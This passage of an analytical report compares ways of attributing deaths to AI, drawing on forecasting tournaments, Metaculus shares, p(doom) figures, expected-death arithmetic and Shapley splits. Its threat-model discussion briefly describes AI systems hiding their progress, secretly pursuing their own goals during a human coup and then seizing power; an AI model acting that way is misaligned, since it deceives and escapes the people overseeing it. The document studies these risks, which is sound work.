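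Assigning emissions by share of electricity also differs from the but-for test. Suppose a data centre uses 10 per cent of a region's electricity, half the region's supply comes from fossil fuels, and power-station pollution kills 100 people a year there. By the averaging rule, the data centre accounts for 10 deaths. But if it closed, the wind farms and nuclear plants might keep running while the fossil-fuel plants cut their output by a fifth, which would prevent about 20 deaths. The number of deaths could change again over a longer period, because new data centres might lead companies to build solar farms or keep old coal plants open. Han and colleagues say rising demand is already delaying the closure of some coal plants.

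Han and colleagues describe their results as population-level estimates rather than observed deaths. They call the national impact modest, at about 1.3 per cent of the health costs of burning fuel in US power stations, factories and buildings. If the model is roughly right, the deaths are still a real harm. They come to about 2.5 per terawatt-hour, close to the rate for gas power, and would fall if data centres used cleaner electricity, whatever their computers were doing.

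## How forecasting questions assign deaths to AI

Forecasters have to decide what would count as a death caused by AI before any such death has happened, so the attribution rule is part of the question. The wording matters more for AI than for asteroids because, in many of the scenarios people worry about, AI would kill through another danger. If a terrorist releases a virus that an AI system designed, the deaths fit under both AI and engineered pathogens. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president responds with a nuclear attack, the deaths fit under both AI and nuclear weapons.

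Suppose a forecaster expects at most one catastrophe this century and gives these chances:

| Kind of catastrophe | Chance, % |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 1.0 |
| Nuclear war that leaders start because of an AI system's false alarm | 0.5 |
| Release of an engineered pathogen made without AI | 0.5 |
| Release by a person of a pathogen that only AI could have designed | 1.0 |
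| An AI system killing people on its own initiative, by other means | 0.5 |

If each catastrophe counts under every cause that made a difference, AI ranks first at 2 per cent, ahead of nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens at 1.5 per cent each. These figures add up to 5 per cent, although the chance of any catastrophe is only 3.5 per cent. If each catastrophe counts only under the weapon that killed people, AI falls to 0.5 per cent and ranks last, although the forecaster expects the same events.

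A prediction market that excluded deaths resulting from human decisions would also put AI at 0.5 per cent, because a person releases the pathogen and a leader orders the launch. This rule would suit traders who want to bet on AI escaping human control rather than terrorism. But people would have decided to build the AI system and give it access to whatever it used to kill, so the market would need another rule about which decisions count.

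### The questions in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. They worked in teams and could revise their forecasts after reading each other's arguments. The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT's release.

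Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, gives the two main thresholds. A cause produces a catastrophe if it kills more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and extinction if it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

The organisers wrote a detailed attribution rule for nuclear weapons, which had to be the "direct or proximate cause" of the deaths. They defined "proximate" with a relaxed but-for test, under which the catastrophe had only to be extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before. People who starved in a nuclear winter would therefore count. As a check, the organisers suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the catastrophe would still have been nearly as likely, the weapons did not count as its cause.

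The question about AI was how likely it was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". By the test in the nuclear question, the deaths in a war that began with an AI system's false alarm would count as caused by both AI and nuclear weapons. The one-year limit would be harder to meet for AI, though. A bomb is involved at the moment it explodes, but if someone released a virus three years after an AI system designed it, a strict reader could say that AI was not involved in the year before the deaths.

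If reasonable people disagreed about whether nuclear weapons had caused a catastrophe, a panel of experts would decide. A similar panel for AI might be reluctant to name it as the cause. In experiments, people have judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing.

The tournament handled pathogens differently. FRI's funders worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers saved the question of whether one would for a short survey afterwards. In the tournament, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, participants forecast whether a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of people within five years. Both sets of questions separated engineered pathogens from natural ones. An AI-designed virus is engineered in the ordinary sense of the word, so it fits under both engineered pathogens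 and AI.

### How AI ranked

These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe, % | Extinction, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 0.074 |
| AI | 2.13 | 0.38 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 | 0.0018 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Other natural events | 0.05 | 0.0043 |
| All causes | 9.05 | 1 |

In these forecasts, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, which is about 18 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for nuclear weapons. AI experts gave much higher figures for AI, 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction.

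Most of the reasoning behind this concerned survivors. Several teams thought isolated groups would survive a nuclear war or a plague, and one pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. An AI system trying to kill everyone could keep looking for them. Sceptics replied that it would have no reason to, since people in remote villages would not threaten it.

In Scientific American, a RAND researcher similarly treats nuclear war and pandemics as ways AI might kill people, and concludes that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but AI would still have to reach anyone left uninfected. On this view, bombs and viruses are more likely to cause extinction when an AI system uses them deliberately, which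 helps explain why AI can rank first for extinction even if it has no weapons of its own.

AI's rank also changed when FRI asked about money. Given an extra $10,000 to spend on reducing these risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on such risks, they gave the most to nuclear weapons. They may have thought AI was more neglected than nuclear weapons but not a bigger problem.

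### Where the teams put AI-made pathogens

The teams' written rationales show that some forecasters counted other dangers under AI. One team said many of its members cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another expected armed forces to use AI in their planning and thought this made nuclear war more likely. A third imagined a military computer virus that learned to hide its progress and then launched nuclear weapons during a May Day parade.

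Others thought AI could reduce the same dangers. One team argued that it might make a nuclear first strike less likely and speed up vaccine development. The tournament's questions didn't count these benefits, because a but-for test counts the wars AI causes but not the ones it prevents. As with nuclear power, the gross death count could be high even if AI saved lives overall.

The rationales don't show whether the same forecasters also counted AI-made viruses under pathogens, but the medians give some evidence. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction. If even a tenth of that came from engineered viruses, that would be 0.038 per cent, nearly four times the 0.01 per cent they gave for all engineered pathogens. So either they expected AI to kill mainly in other ways, or many of them left AI-made viruses out of the pathogen figure. The second seems plausible, given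 how often the teams mentioned bioweapons. The evidence is weak, though, because the pathogen figures come from a separate survey that some participants skipped.

Adding up the causes doesn't show whether forecasters counted the same catastrophe under more than one cause. The five catastrophe figures add up to about 8 per cent, less than the 9.05 per cent for all causes. The extinction figures add up to 0.47 per cent, less than half the total for extinction. Double counting would raise these sums, but they could still be lower than the totals, because medians from different questions don't have to add up and the totals can include dangers that the table leaves out.

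### How the short-term forecasts have fared

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and AI experts 24.6 per cent.

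This is weaker support for the experts' higher estimates of the danger than it looks, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. That is partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and carbon capture. FRI also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule of always predicting no change.

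Among the superforecasters who answered the survey after the tournament, the median forecast during the tournament had been a 0.225 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. When FRI asked them to assume that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, or would transform the world as much in some other way, their estimate of human extinction by 2100 rose to 1 per cent. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 per cent. A superforecaster who now expects such AI well before 2070 should therefore put the risk at about 1 per cent, which is still below the experts' estimates.

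FRI tried to reward accuracy on the long-range questions by asking participants to predict each other's forecasts. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction caused by AI was 0.088 per cent. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because the score measures how well someone predicts other people's forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

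The choice of experts also affected the results. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), one reader quoted the report's finding that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Many people in that movement were already worried about AI. Another reader pointed to a separate survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less sensitive to the question format. That is likely, but even a small fraction of this effect would matter for forecasts well below 1 per cent.

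### Separating the ways AI could cause extinction

In 2023 FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population under one million or a tiny world economy.

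The researchers also asked about the next thousand years, this time dividing the bad outcomes into categories that could not overlap. AI could cause extinction intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse by people. It could also halve the population or make life very unpleasant for those who remained. The median forecast for the chance of at least one of these was 40 per cent in the worried group and 30 per cent among the sceptics.

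Much of the earlier disagreement was therefore about timing and which outcomes to include. The worried group expected AI to overtake humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The broader question also included a future in which nobody dies but average well-being falls below 4 out of 10, so the 30 and 40 per cent are not estimates of the chance of mass death.

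Because the categories are exclusive, someone who attributes deaths from misuse to the terrorist can subtract that category and keep the rest, which the tournament's questions didn't allow. The categories still don't separate AI from nuclear weapons or pathogens, since an AI system that intentionally caused extinction might use either.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, theoretical arguments generally did not move the sceptics, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Their 0.12 per cent estimate dates from May 2023, so they may give a higher figure after three more years of progress.

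### Metaculus and the shares that exceed 100 per cent

The *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, divides responsibility for a hypothetical global catastrophe among possible causes. Forecasters estimate the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to each cause. A catastrophe is defined as a fall of at least 10 per cent in the world's population within five years. In June 2026, 468 forecasters put the chance that AI would be the cause at 25 per cent.

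| Cause | Share, % | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25 | June 2026 |
| Nuclear war | 23 | August 2025 |
| Biotechnology | 23 | July 2025 |
| Other risks | 20.6 | October 2024 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10 | August 2025 |
| Natural pandemics | 9 | October 2024 |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5 | July 2025 |
| Total | 113.1 | |

If each catastrophe had one main cause, the shares should add up to 100 per cent. Double counting could explain why they add up to more, since an AI-designed virus is due to both AI and biotechnology. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* suggests another explanation, that more than one catastrophe could occur, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered plague in 2060.

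Repeated catastrophes can produce such an excess, but it is usually small. Suppose there were only two possible causes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a catastrophe by 2100. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 per cent. Each cause would be responsible for a catastrophe in about 53 per cent of the futures that had any, so the shares would add up to about 105 per cent.

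Inconsistent forecasting could also produce the whole excess, because the figures come from different dates and different groups of people. Only 33 people had answered the "other risks" question in *Ragnarök Question Series* (Tamay, 2021). Without that question, the shares add up to 92.5 per cent, so a 7.5 per cent share for "other risks" would leave no excess.

Low participation in one question can't fully explain why the forecasts add up to more than 100 per cent, though. An older set of the same seven forecasts added up to 132 per cent, or 111 per cent without "other risks". Some forecasters may have counted mixed cases twice, or people may overrate whichever cause they are asked about. Readers can't tell which from the published medians, because forecasters did not have to answer all seven questions or make their answers add up to 100 per cent.

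AI's share has fallen since October 2024, when 368 forecasters on Tamay's question put it at 35 per cent. It could have fallen because other dangers grew or because new forecasters with different views joined, so the drop doesn't show that forecasters came to think AI was safer. Nuclear war's share on Metaculus rose from 22 per cent in June 2025 to 23 per cent two months later, so AI's lead over it in the table is too small to mean much.

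A more severe threshold changes the order here too. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a biological catastrophe a 7 per cent chance of reducing the population by 95 per cent or more, and a nanotechnology catastrophe a 49 per cent chance. The Metaculus question about climate, which lists related forecasts, gave 5 per cent for nuclear war. Multiplying each chance by that catastrophe's share in the table gives 1.6 per cent for biotechnology and about 1.2 per cent for nuclear war. Nanotechnology, last by share, also comes to about 1.2 per cent. Teams in the 2022 tournament listed nanobots among the ways AI might kill people, so some nanotechnology deaths could also be counted under AI.

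### AI and human-caused epidemics

Forecasters can avoid choosing between AI and pathogens as the cause of death by estimating the risk with and without a particular AI capability. FRI did this in a 2025 study of human-caused epidemics. Experts put the risk at about 0.3 per cent a year, rising to about 1.5 per cent if AI reached a specified capability. Over ten years, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from about 3 per cent to about 14 per cent.

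On those figures, 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points of risk, or 80 per cent, depend on the AI capability. The calculation resembles the one for smoking, with AI as the risk factor and the epidemic as the disease. A person would still have caused all these epidemics, so a market that excluded human decisions would count none of them under AI.

The 80 per cent figure is correct only if the AI capability is the sole difference between the two futures. By the time AI is that capable, laboratory equipment may also be cheaper and more people may know how to use it. Experts who allowed for these changes would estimate a higher risk, and some of the increase would have happened without AI. Confounding can affect forecasts as well as studies of past deaths.

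After an epidemic, someone would also have to establish that people had caused it. A participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted, about a question on engineered outbreaks, that there might be no immediate clear sign of this, such as an admission of responsibility. Finding AI's part would be harder still, because investigators might be able to tell from the virus's genes that someone had altered them, but not whether that person had learned how from a chatbot or a textbook.

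### The odds in the 2026 debate

The forecasts that reached the most people in 2026 were personal estimates with no rule for attributing deaths to AI. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn attention to the odds of catastrophe that AI researchers discuss among themselves. Some of these odds were 10 or 20 per cent, and others were far higher.

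People often call such an estimate p(doom), the probability that AI causes a disaster on the largest scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who give 20 per cent and 5 per cent may therefore agree about both risks, if the first is including collapse and the second is counting only extinction.

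Older estimates also measure different outcomes. Hadshar's comparison of forecasts includes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14 per cent for the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. It appears beside forecasts of the chance that a tenth of humanity will die, although $1 trillion of damage need not kill anyone. The philosopher Toby Ord gave AI a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which could happen with everyone still alive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers only events that kill all or almost all humans.

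Metaculus's 25 per cent is the chance that AI is the cause if a catastrophe happens, not a p(doom). Multiplying it by the superforecasters' 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 gives about a 2.3 per cent chance of one caused by AI, close to their direct estimate of 2.13 per cent. The tournament's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20 per cent, which would give 5 per cent for AI, less than half the AI experts' direct estimate.

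## Where AI ranks under different attribution rules

Heart disease kills 8.9 million people a year, while AI has a disputed chance of killing everyone. Researchers can rank the two together by converting that chance into expected deaths per year. They multiply the probability of the event by the number of deaths it would cause, then divide by the number of years the forecast covers.

### From a probability to deaths per year

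In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave it 3 per cent. With 8.2 billion people and 78 years, the arithmetic is:

0.0038 × 8.2 billion ÷ 78 ≈ 400,000 deaths a year

0.03 × 8.2 billion ÷ 78 ≈ 3.2 million deaths a year

The lower figure is below the GBD's estimate of 670,000 malaria deaths. The higher one would rank fourth among the GBD's causes of death, just behind chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

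The newest forecasts estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so they give only a minimum number of deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of human experts put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 5 per cent. The median forecast of four leading AI models was 12.3 per cent.

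| Forecast | Chance by 2100, % | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38 | 8.2 billion | 0.4 million |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3 | 8.2 billion | 3.2 million |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 5 | At least 820 million | At least 0.55 million |
| AI models, 2026 | 12.3 | At least 820 million | At least 1.4 million |

The last two rows would be higher if some catastrophes killed everyone. The 2022 superforecasters' figures imply that about 18 per cent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. If the rest killed exactly a tenth of all people, the average catastrophe would kill about 26 per cent of humanity, and the 2026 rows would rise to 1.4 million and 3.5 million.

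Some personal estimates are far higher. Evan Hubinger's is more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) reports that he gave the period as the next decade. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years comes to 82 million expected deaths a year, more than the 60 million people who now die each year from all causes.

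AI's rank depends mainly on whose estimate of extinction risk we use. Over the 74 years to 2100, a 1 per cent chance of extinction from AI puts AI about level with road crashes in expected deaths per year, and an 8 per cent chance puts it level with heart disease.

An average over 74 years also hides when the deaths are expected. The AI models estimated only a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months, or at least 82,000 expected deaths, fewer than road crashes cause in a month. Between the end of 2030 and the end of 2050, their estimate rises by about 5.5 percentage points, or at least 2.3 million expected deaths a year. A person can therefore consistently rank AI as a minor threat this year and as one of the largest over the next 25 years.

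### Five rankings side by side

The last row of the next table uses the 2022 superforecasters' medians for both extinction and smaller catastrophes, again assuming that the smaller ones kill exactly a tenth of humanity. This puts expected deaths from AI at 580,000 a year instead of 400,000. The other rows use figures from earlier sections.

| Rule | Largest threats, deaths a year | AI, deaths a year | AI's place |
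|---|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Heart disease 8.9 million; stroke 6.8 million; chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.4 million | 0 | Not listed |
| Risk factor | Air pollution 8.1 million | No estimate | Not listed |
| Government | Twentieth-century democide, 1.7 or 2.6 million on average | 0, because the state is charged | Not listed |
| Technology | Fossil-fuel pollution 1 to 5 million; road vehicles 1.2 million; nuclear power about 50 | Tens to low hundreds, leaving out war | Near nuclear power |
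| Expected deaths | AI 580,000; nuclear weapons 490,000; natural and engineered pathogens about 100,000 each | 580,000 | First among possible catastrophes |

High blood pressure probably belongs at or near the top of the second row too, because it causes the loss of slightly more years of healthy life than air pollution does. The rows overlap, so their deaths can't be added together.

AI has a number in only two rows, and the two numbers differ by a factor of thousands. The figure for nuclear weapons also depends on the counting rule. They have killed nobody in war since 1945, so a tally of recent deaths would put them at zero, but they rank second by expected deaths.

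The figures for governments are Rummel's totals of 174 million and 262 million deaths divided by 100 years. The world had only about 3 billion people on average during that century, so the same rates of killing per person would mean roughly 4.8 million or 7.2 million deaths a year today, more than AI's expected deaths in any row of the first table. But governments today don't kill at that rate. Uppsala counted about 5,900 people killed by governments in attacks on civilians in 2025, though its count is narrower than Rummel's and leaves out famine and prisons. Whether governments rank above AI depends heavily on whether the twentieth century is a good guide to this one.

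### Dividing one epidemic between two causes

Some deaths expected from AI would also count as deaths from pathogens or nuclear weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed about 67 per cent of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30 per cent if slowly. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a smaller share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right. Part of this disagreement is about attribution, so better forecasts alone wouldn't settle it.

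Human-caused epidemics illustrate the attribution problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people to rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

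Under the but-for test, AI accounts for 1.2 of those 1.5 percentage points and pathogens account for all 1.5, because an epidemic requires a pathogen. These amounts add up to 2.7 points, more than the total risk of 1.5.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of a partnership, avoids this double counting. We add the causes one at a time, in every possible order. Each cause's share is the average increase in risk when we add it, across all orders.

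| Order | Added by AI, points | Added by pathogens, points |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then pathogens | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pathogens first, then AI | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The shares now add up to 1.5. The calculation assumes that AI can't cause an epidemic without a pathogen, and that the AI capability is the only difference between the two futures. It also gives both orders equal weight, which splits the extra 1.2 points equally between AI and pathogens. This equal split is a convention, like de Waal's rule of assigning half a famine's deaths to each responsible party, and no experiment could show that it is more correct than a split of 80 to 20.

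The result also depends on which causes we list. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's dangerous knowledge as the hazard in such an attack, but classifies the acting party as human. If we add the person who releases the pathogen as a third cause, AI's share falls from 0.6 to 0.4 points, and the person and the pathogen get 0.55 each. The original 0.3 points depend on only the person and the pathogen, so each gets 0.15. The extra 1.2 points depend on all three causes, so each gets 0.4.

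If we then split AI into the model and the company that released it, and both are necessary, each gets 0.3, which brings their combined share back to 0.6. Someone can make AI look more or less dangerous by choosing how finely to divide the causes, as with the types of stroke in the GBD's rankings.

The 1.5 per cent may also be too high. An OpenAI model matched the team of virologists in 2025, which experts had mostly expected only after 2030. If the forecast is taken literally, the risk should already have reached 1.5 per cent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed a different panel about outbreaks in 2028, the median was still 0.3 per cent (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

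The forecasters' estimate fell to 0.2 per cent once they learned the results of a randomised trial with 153 novices. Only 5.2 per cent of those with access to AI models completed all three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. If AI caused all of an increase from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, its share would be 0.4 percentage points under the but-for rule and 0.2 under the Shapley rule. The evidence about AI's usefulness matters at least as much here as the choice of rule.

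### The argument that governments are the larger killer

Some people accept that AI is dangerous but wouldn't rank it as a separate threat. They argue that governments do most of the world's deliberate killing, so AI matters mainly for the power it gives them. The economist Bryan Caplan makes much of the historical case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He counts over 100 million civilians killed by totalitarian governments in the twentieth century.

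Caplan argues that these governments needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to change how people behaved. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and it loosened only when new leaders would no longer accept the loss of lives and wealth. Those leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to see. Such a government could also use new technology to screen out secret doubters or keep its leader alive. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a government like this would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

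Rummel found that totalitarian regimes killed 0.40 per cent of their population a year. A world government that killed at that rate would kill 33 million people a year, or 33 billion over a thousand years, which is four times as many people as are now alive. But Caplan thinks that drugs or genetic engineering could make people so docile that their rulers would hardly need violence. A ranking by deaths would then place such a government near the bottom, although Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

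Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. After a coup, AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future, which would solve the succession problem that weakened the Soviet Union.

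Caplan doubted that one country could use an AI breakthrough to take over the world, because modern communications would soon spread it to rivals. Forethought answers that once AI can do AI research, the leading project could pull much further ahead. Caplan's doubt looks weaker if the leader improves its systems faster than rivals can copy them, but nobody has yet observed such a race.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophic outcome through centralised power by 2030 above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. But "catastrophic" there could mean $100 billion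 of damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so their estimate isn't a forecast of deaths.

The main objection to ranking threats only by past deaths is that an AI system acting on its own has no record to count. Nuclear weapons had no record in 1944 either. Such a ranking puts any new technology last, however dangerous it is.

AI takeovers and coups by people using AI are hard to separate. A dictator needs people to fight, administer and produce, and so would an AI system trying to take power. If AI can do all that work for a dictator, it can also do it for itself. Forethought warns that AI systems might help people carry out a coup while secretly pursuing their own goals, then seize power from those people. By the but-for test, both the plotters and the AI would have caused the deaths that followed.

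The history of democide is a strong reason to limit how much power AI gives to any ruler. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous mainly in the hands of rulers. Showing that would require a forecast of how much of the risk from AI depends on rulers, which can't be derived from records that predate AI.

### Observed deaths and subjective probabilities

Shendruk objects that extinction percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Caplan defends such numbers because they clarify debate. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may be thinking of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and someone who states a number has to revise it when new evidence arrives. These are good reasons to state probabilities, but not to trust them as much as a count of deaths.

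Estimates of expected deaths from AI vary far more than the GBD's interval for heart disease, which runs from 8.0 to 9.7 million deaths. The lowest AI estimate from earlier sections, 0.088 per cent, is from the superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts. It gives about 90,000 expected deaths a year, while Hubinger's estimate gives 82 million, about 900 times as many. Expected deaths are also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. A 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 1,000 expected deaths a year, and nobody can reliably tell that chance from 1 in a million.

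Observed averages can be far too low when a few rare disasters cause most of the deaths, as with hydropower. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Suppose a danger kills 1,000 people in an ordinary year and 100 million once every 200 years on average. The true average is about 500,000 deaths a year, but there is a 78 per cent chance that 50 years of records would contain no disaster, in which case the observed average would be 1,000.

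Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied deaths in wars over the past two thousand years and concluded that the true average death toll is considerably larger than the average in the historical record. Their result weakens the case for relying on observed deaths alone. It doesn't raise AI's rank relative to governments, because deaths from war are heavy-tailed too.

A minimum death toll can mislead for the same reason. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a future in which AI helps many more science graduates make pathogens and plan attacks. In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 14 times the 100,000 threshold in the surveys. Multiplying the added risk by the threshold would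 give 850 expected deaths a year.

Calculating expected deaths also requires a mean, but most of these surveys report medians. Suppose 99 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.4 per cent and one puts it at 100 per cent. The median is 0.4 per cent and the mean is 1.4 per cent, so using the mean more than triples the expected deaths. The mean is the better summary if we have no idea which forecaster is right, but if we think the one at 100 per cent is being careless, the median limits the effect of that forecast.

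The mean is sometimes lower than the median. For 2050, estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent with a median of 6 per cent, which implies a mean of about 5.3 per cent.

Another objection is that expected deaths leave out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at its present size, with people living to 80, roughly 100 billion more people would be born. Including them would make extinction about 13 times as bad. Many philosophers think that preventing a person's existence harms no one, while others think that those lost lives matter more than anything else counted. They aren't deaths under either view, and a ranking that included them for AI would also have to include the descendants that every child who dies of malaria would have had.

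Weighting deaths by years of life lost is less controversial and still changes the order. Extinction would kill children as well as old people, so each death would take away perhaps 50 years of life, compared with about 20 for heart disease. The AI experts' 3 per cent estimate would mean about 160 million years of life lost annually, close to heart disease's 183 million, even though heart disease causes almost three times as many deaths.

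### Matching the rule to the decision

To decide whom to blame for a particular death, a court needs evidence about whether the AI system made a difference and whether anyone knew, or should have known, that it could. An estimate of expected deaths can't establish either. A court could still punish a company for recklessly exposing people to danger, as it can punish a dangerous driver who hits nobody, but it would need evidence about what the company did.

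The Shapley value is also poorly suited to assigning blame, because it gives a murderer and a virus equal shares of the blame for an epidemic if both were equally necessary. Rummel's approach is more suitable because it is based on what the people in charge intended or knew, but applying it to an AI system requires deciding whether the system can be guilty of anything.

The experts in the MIT study assigned primary responsibility for AI risks mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. But their definition of responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and causal influence, so their answer is more useful for deciding who should prevent a death than for deciding whom to punish afterwards.

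Regulators need counts that can overlap, as in the GBD's analysis of risk factors. A regulator of AI models wants to know how much risk would disappear if the models were safer, and a regulator of laboratories wants to know how much would disappear if pathogens were better controlled. Attributing 1.2 points to AI and 1.5 to pathogens can both be right, because some of the same risk counts toward each. An AI regulator who used the Shapley share of 0.6 points would undervalue fully effective safeguards by half.

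The best measure is how much an actual policy would reduce the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Neither the but-for charge nor the Shapley share measures this reduction.

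For AI products already in use, a technology count is the best starting point, as long as regulators also estimate the deaths those products prevent. Regulators will probably get more evidence on serious accidents. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such accidents may have little in common with extinction, but they would show which safeguards fail.

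Funders of prevention need expected deaths because they must act before a catastrophe happens. They should compare what another dollar would achieve, not the size of each threat. Suppose $100 million could either prevent 20,000 malaria deaths or lower the chance of extinction from AI by 0.001 percentage points. The second option would prevent 82,000 expected deaths. But a health charity can check whether malaria deaths fell, while nobody could measure such a small change in the chance of extinction. If the money lowered that chance by only a tenth as much, preventing malaria would be the better choice. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund both, and to prefer work on AI whose results someone can test.

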